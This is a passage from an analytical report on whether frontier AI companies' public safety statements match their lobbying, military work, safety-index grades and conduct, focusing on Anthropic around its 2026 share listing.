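The companies' calls for restraint are similarly vague. *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO* (Stan, 2026) reported that within a fortnight in June 2026, both companies called for a global slowdown, released flagship models and filed to sell shares. Each company had endorsed only a slowdown that others would join, so these actions did not contradict its call, even if they seem hypocritical. According to the index, the conditions were that several well-resourced companies in several countries, including China, agree to identical terms that outsiders could verify. A company acting alone can't break such a commitment, so releasing a model is not evidence of whether it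 would honor one.

The companies reversed themselves more clearly on military work. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all banned military uses of their models, but between 2024 and 2026 they gradually began to seek defense partnerships. Anthropic, however, kept the two limits at issue in its dispute with the Pentagon.

But the index also describes Amodei's response to questions about Anthropic's possible role in an American strike that reportedly killed around 120 children. He said he did not know how the military had used the system, and that the use did not violate the company's red lines because a person had made the final decision. This may be an accurate reading of Anthropic's rule on autonomous weapons, but a company can keep such a rule and still be unable to explain what its product did. De and colleagues found this part of accountability missing from company documents.

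### Lobbying

A company's private statements to legislators are a better test of its governance language than another public essay, but official records give only limited evidence of them. American lobbying disclosures list how much a company spent and which bills it discussed, but not whether it wanted those bills stronger or weaker. Political donations are also ambiguous, because a candidate who favors light rules for AI has positions on many other subjects. A leaked draft bill is more informative than either.

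Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Examines Anthropic's IPO Filing and Its AI Narrative* (2026) reports that a draft bill leaked in October 2026 after Anthropic had secretly circulated it to American lawmakers. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) judged the draft stronger than the similar Frontier Act in some ways and weaker in others. He thought it was not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law.

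The draft is consistent with Anthropic's June position on state laws if its safety rules were at least as strong as the June framework's and it left alone the states' other powers, such as child protection. Mowshowitz gives reason to doubt that the rules were strong enough. But people who want stricter rules than Anthropic does could reject even a draft that matched the June framework.

Wilkins (2026), in *Anthropic Secretly Lobbying Government to Only Shut Down an AI Model*, focused on the threshold for government action, which required that a model be poised to kill more than 50 people. California's and New York's catastrophic-risk rules use the same number, but its effect depends on the kind of law. A high threshold in a disclosure law means that companies don't have to report on smaller dangers, while in a law about shutting models down it could mean that officials can't stop a model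 they expect to kill 40 people. Anthropic's June proposals described the power to block models with an "unacceptable" risk, which sounds broader to a reader who doesn't know the threshold.

Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that advocates AI regulation, asked publicly why anyone should trust the company after this. Amodei replied that Anthropic's strategy had always been a "race to the top", in which a responsible company at the frontier raises the standard for the rest. This explains why Anthropic builds frontier models, but not why a company that wants legislation on AI transparency kept its own bill secret. Companies often draft bills for legislators, and confidentiality can make negotiation easier, but it also prevents the public from checking whether a company asks for the same thing in private as it does in public.

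Critics accuse other companies besides Anthropic of inconsistency. The index recommends that OpenAI and Google DeepMind bring their policy positions into line with their stated safety commitments, and it makes no such recommendation to Anthropic. Even so, OpenAI and Google DeepMind both got a B− for information sharing, the domain that includes policy engagement. Policy engagement is only one of ten indicators in that domain, so a company can make up for lobbying against safety rules by publishing technical details. That indicator alone is a better guide than the domain grade to whether a company's lobbying matches its statements.

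### The "MisAnthropic" statement

On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. In it, the group accuses Anthropic of using "safety branding" to win over investors, employees and the public while racing to build AI that improves itself. It says that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and calls on people to reject its "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good".

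The signatories included three Fields medalists, the psychologist Steven Pinker, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, founders of the campaign group PauseAI, and Guillaume Verdon, who wants AI development to go faster. There were more than 1,000 by November 24, according to *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Gary Marcus, who had dismissed talk of human extinction as fantasy, signed alongside people who fear extinction. The signatories therefore agree that Anthropic's image is misleading even though they disagree about how dangerous AI is. Most of them, however, have no special knowledge of what happens inside the company, so their prominence is not evidence that the charges are true.

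*‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) sets out the three charges in the center's announcement, one of which is that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI but presents it to investors as a core advantage. These positions are in tension, but Anthropic has not broken a commitment, because it never promised to leave such systems to others. It also warned investors in its prospectus that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*) and that the company's views on safety could provoke "political backlash" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). These warnings are weak evidence of sincerity, since a company that sells shares has legal reasons to list every risk it can think of.

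The charge that Anthropic weakened its safety pledges has the best support. The statement's claim that Anthropic did so "quietly" is hard to defend, because Anthropic published the revised pledges, GovAI analyzed them, and the center's own newsletter covered the change. The remaining charge, that Anthropic lobbied to weaken safety bills, depends on the text of each bill and what Anthropic asked legislators to change.

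Ten days after the statement, Nolan quoted an Anthropic spokesperson as saying that the company had tried "to make safety something on which AI companies compete" and remained true to its vision. The quoted remarks don't address the pause pledge or the lobbying. Former employees told Nolan that Anthropic had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew to more than 5,000 people. Few outsiders can observe a company's culture, and the institute concedes that its index may undervalue culture.

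The statement and the index don't necessarily conflict. Anthropic could be the most careful of the nine companies and still not be careful enough, and its grade was only a C+. David Krueger, one of the index's seven reviewers, signed the statement, as did Tegmark, so it is difficult to argue that Anthropic ranked first because the people behind the index favored it.

### Whether safety language goes with safety practice

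Nobody appears to have compared many companies' rates of safety language with an independent measure of their conduct. Existing figures allow only a rough comparison, which the table shows for the four companies that both the institute and Wang and colleagues assessed. The last column gives the Financial Times' count of words about risk, safety and regulation, which covered only two of the four.

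| Company | White House indicators met, to end of 2024 | Index grade, evidence to June 2026 | Mentions per 1,000 words, January to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 24 of 30 | C+ (2.66) | 5 |
| OpenAI | 25 of 30 | C (2.28) | 0.6 |
| Google | 23 of 30 | C (2.01) | Not counted |
| Meta | 20 of 30 | D+ (1.32) | Not counted |

Anthropic's grade was 0.38 points higher than OpenAI's, slightly more than the difference between a C and a C+. At the end of 2024, OpenAI had been ahead by one indicator. If safety language accompanies better practice at these two companies, they differ far less in practice than in language.

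Companies that say little about safety have received poor grades in the index more reliably than companies that say a lot have received good ones. Moreno and Aaronson's study found no mention of responsible AI on the websites of xAI and DeepSeek, and both companies failed. So did Mistral, whose leaders, according to the institute, consistently downplay the risks of frontier models. The pattern is partly a result of how the grading works, since reviewers have little to credit when a company publishes nothing.

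Wealth could produce the same pattern. In the White House study, the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, averaged 74.4%, while the other ten averaged 40.7%. The six include Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, which can afford both large safety teams and people to write about them. A correlation between words and conduct might therefore show only that rich companies say and do more about safety.

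Even a careful study could easily miss a moderate relation between word rates and grades, because there are so few companies. With nine companies, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.67 to reach statistical significance at the usual 0.05 level, and with 16 it would have to exceed about 0.50. Researchers could address this by following each company over several years, and by measuring conduct from evidence that the company doesn't write itself, such as outsiders' tests, incident records and releases that it delayed when a test went badly.
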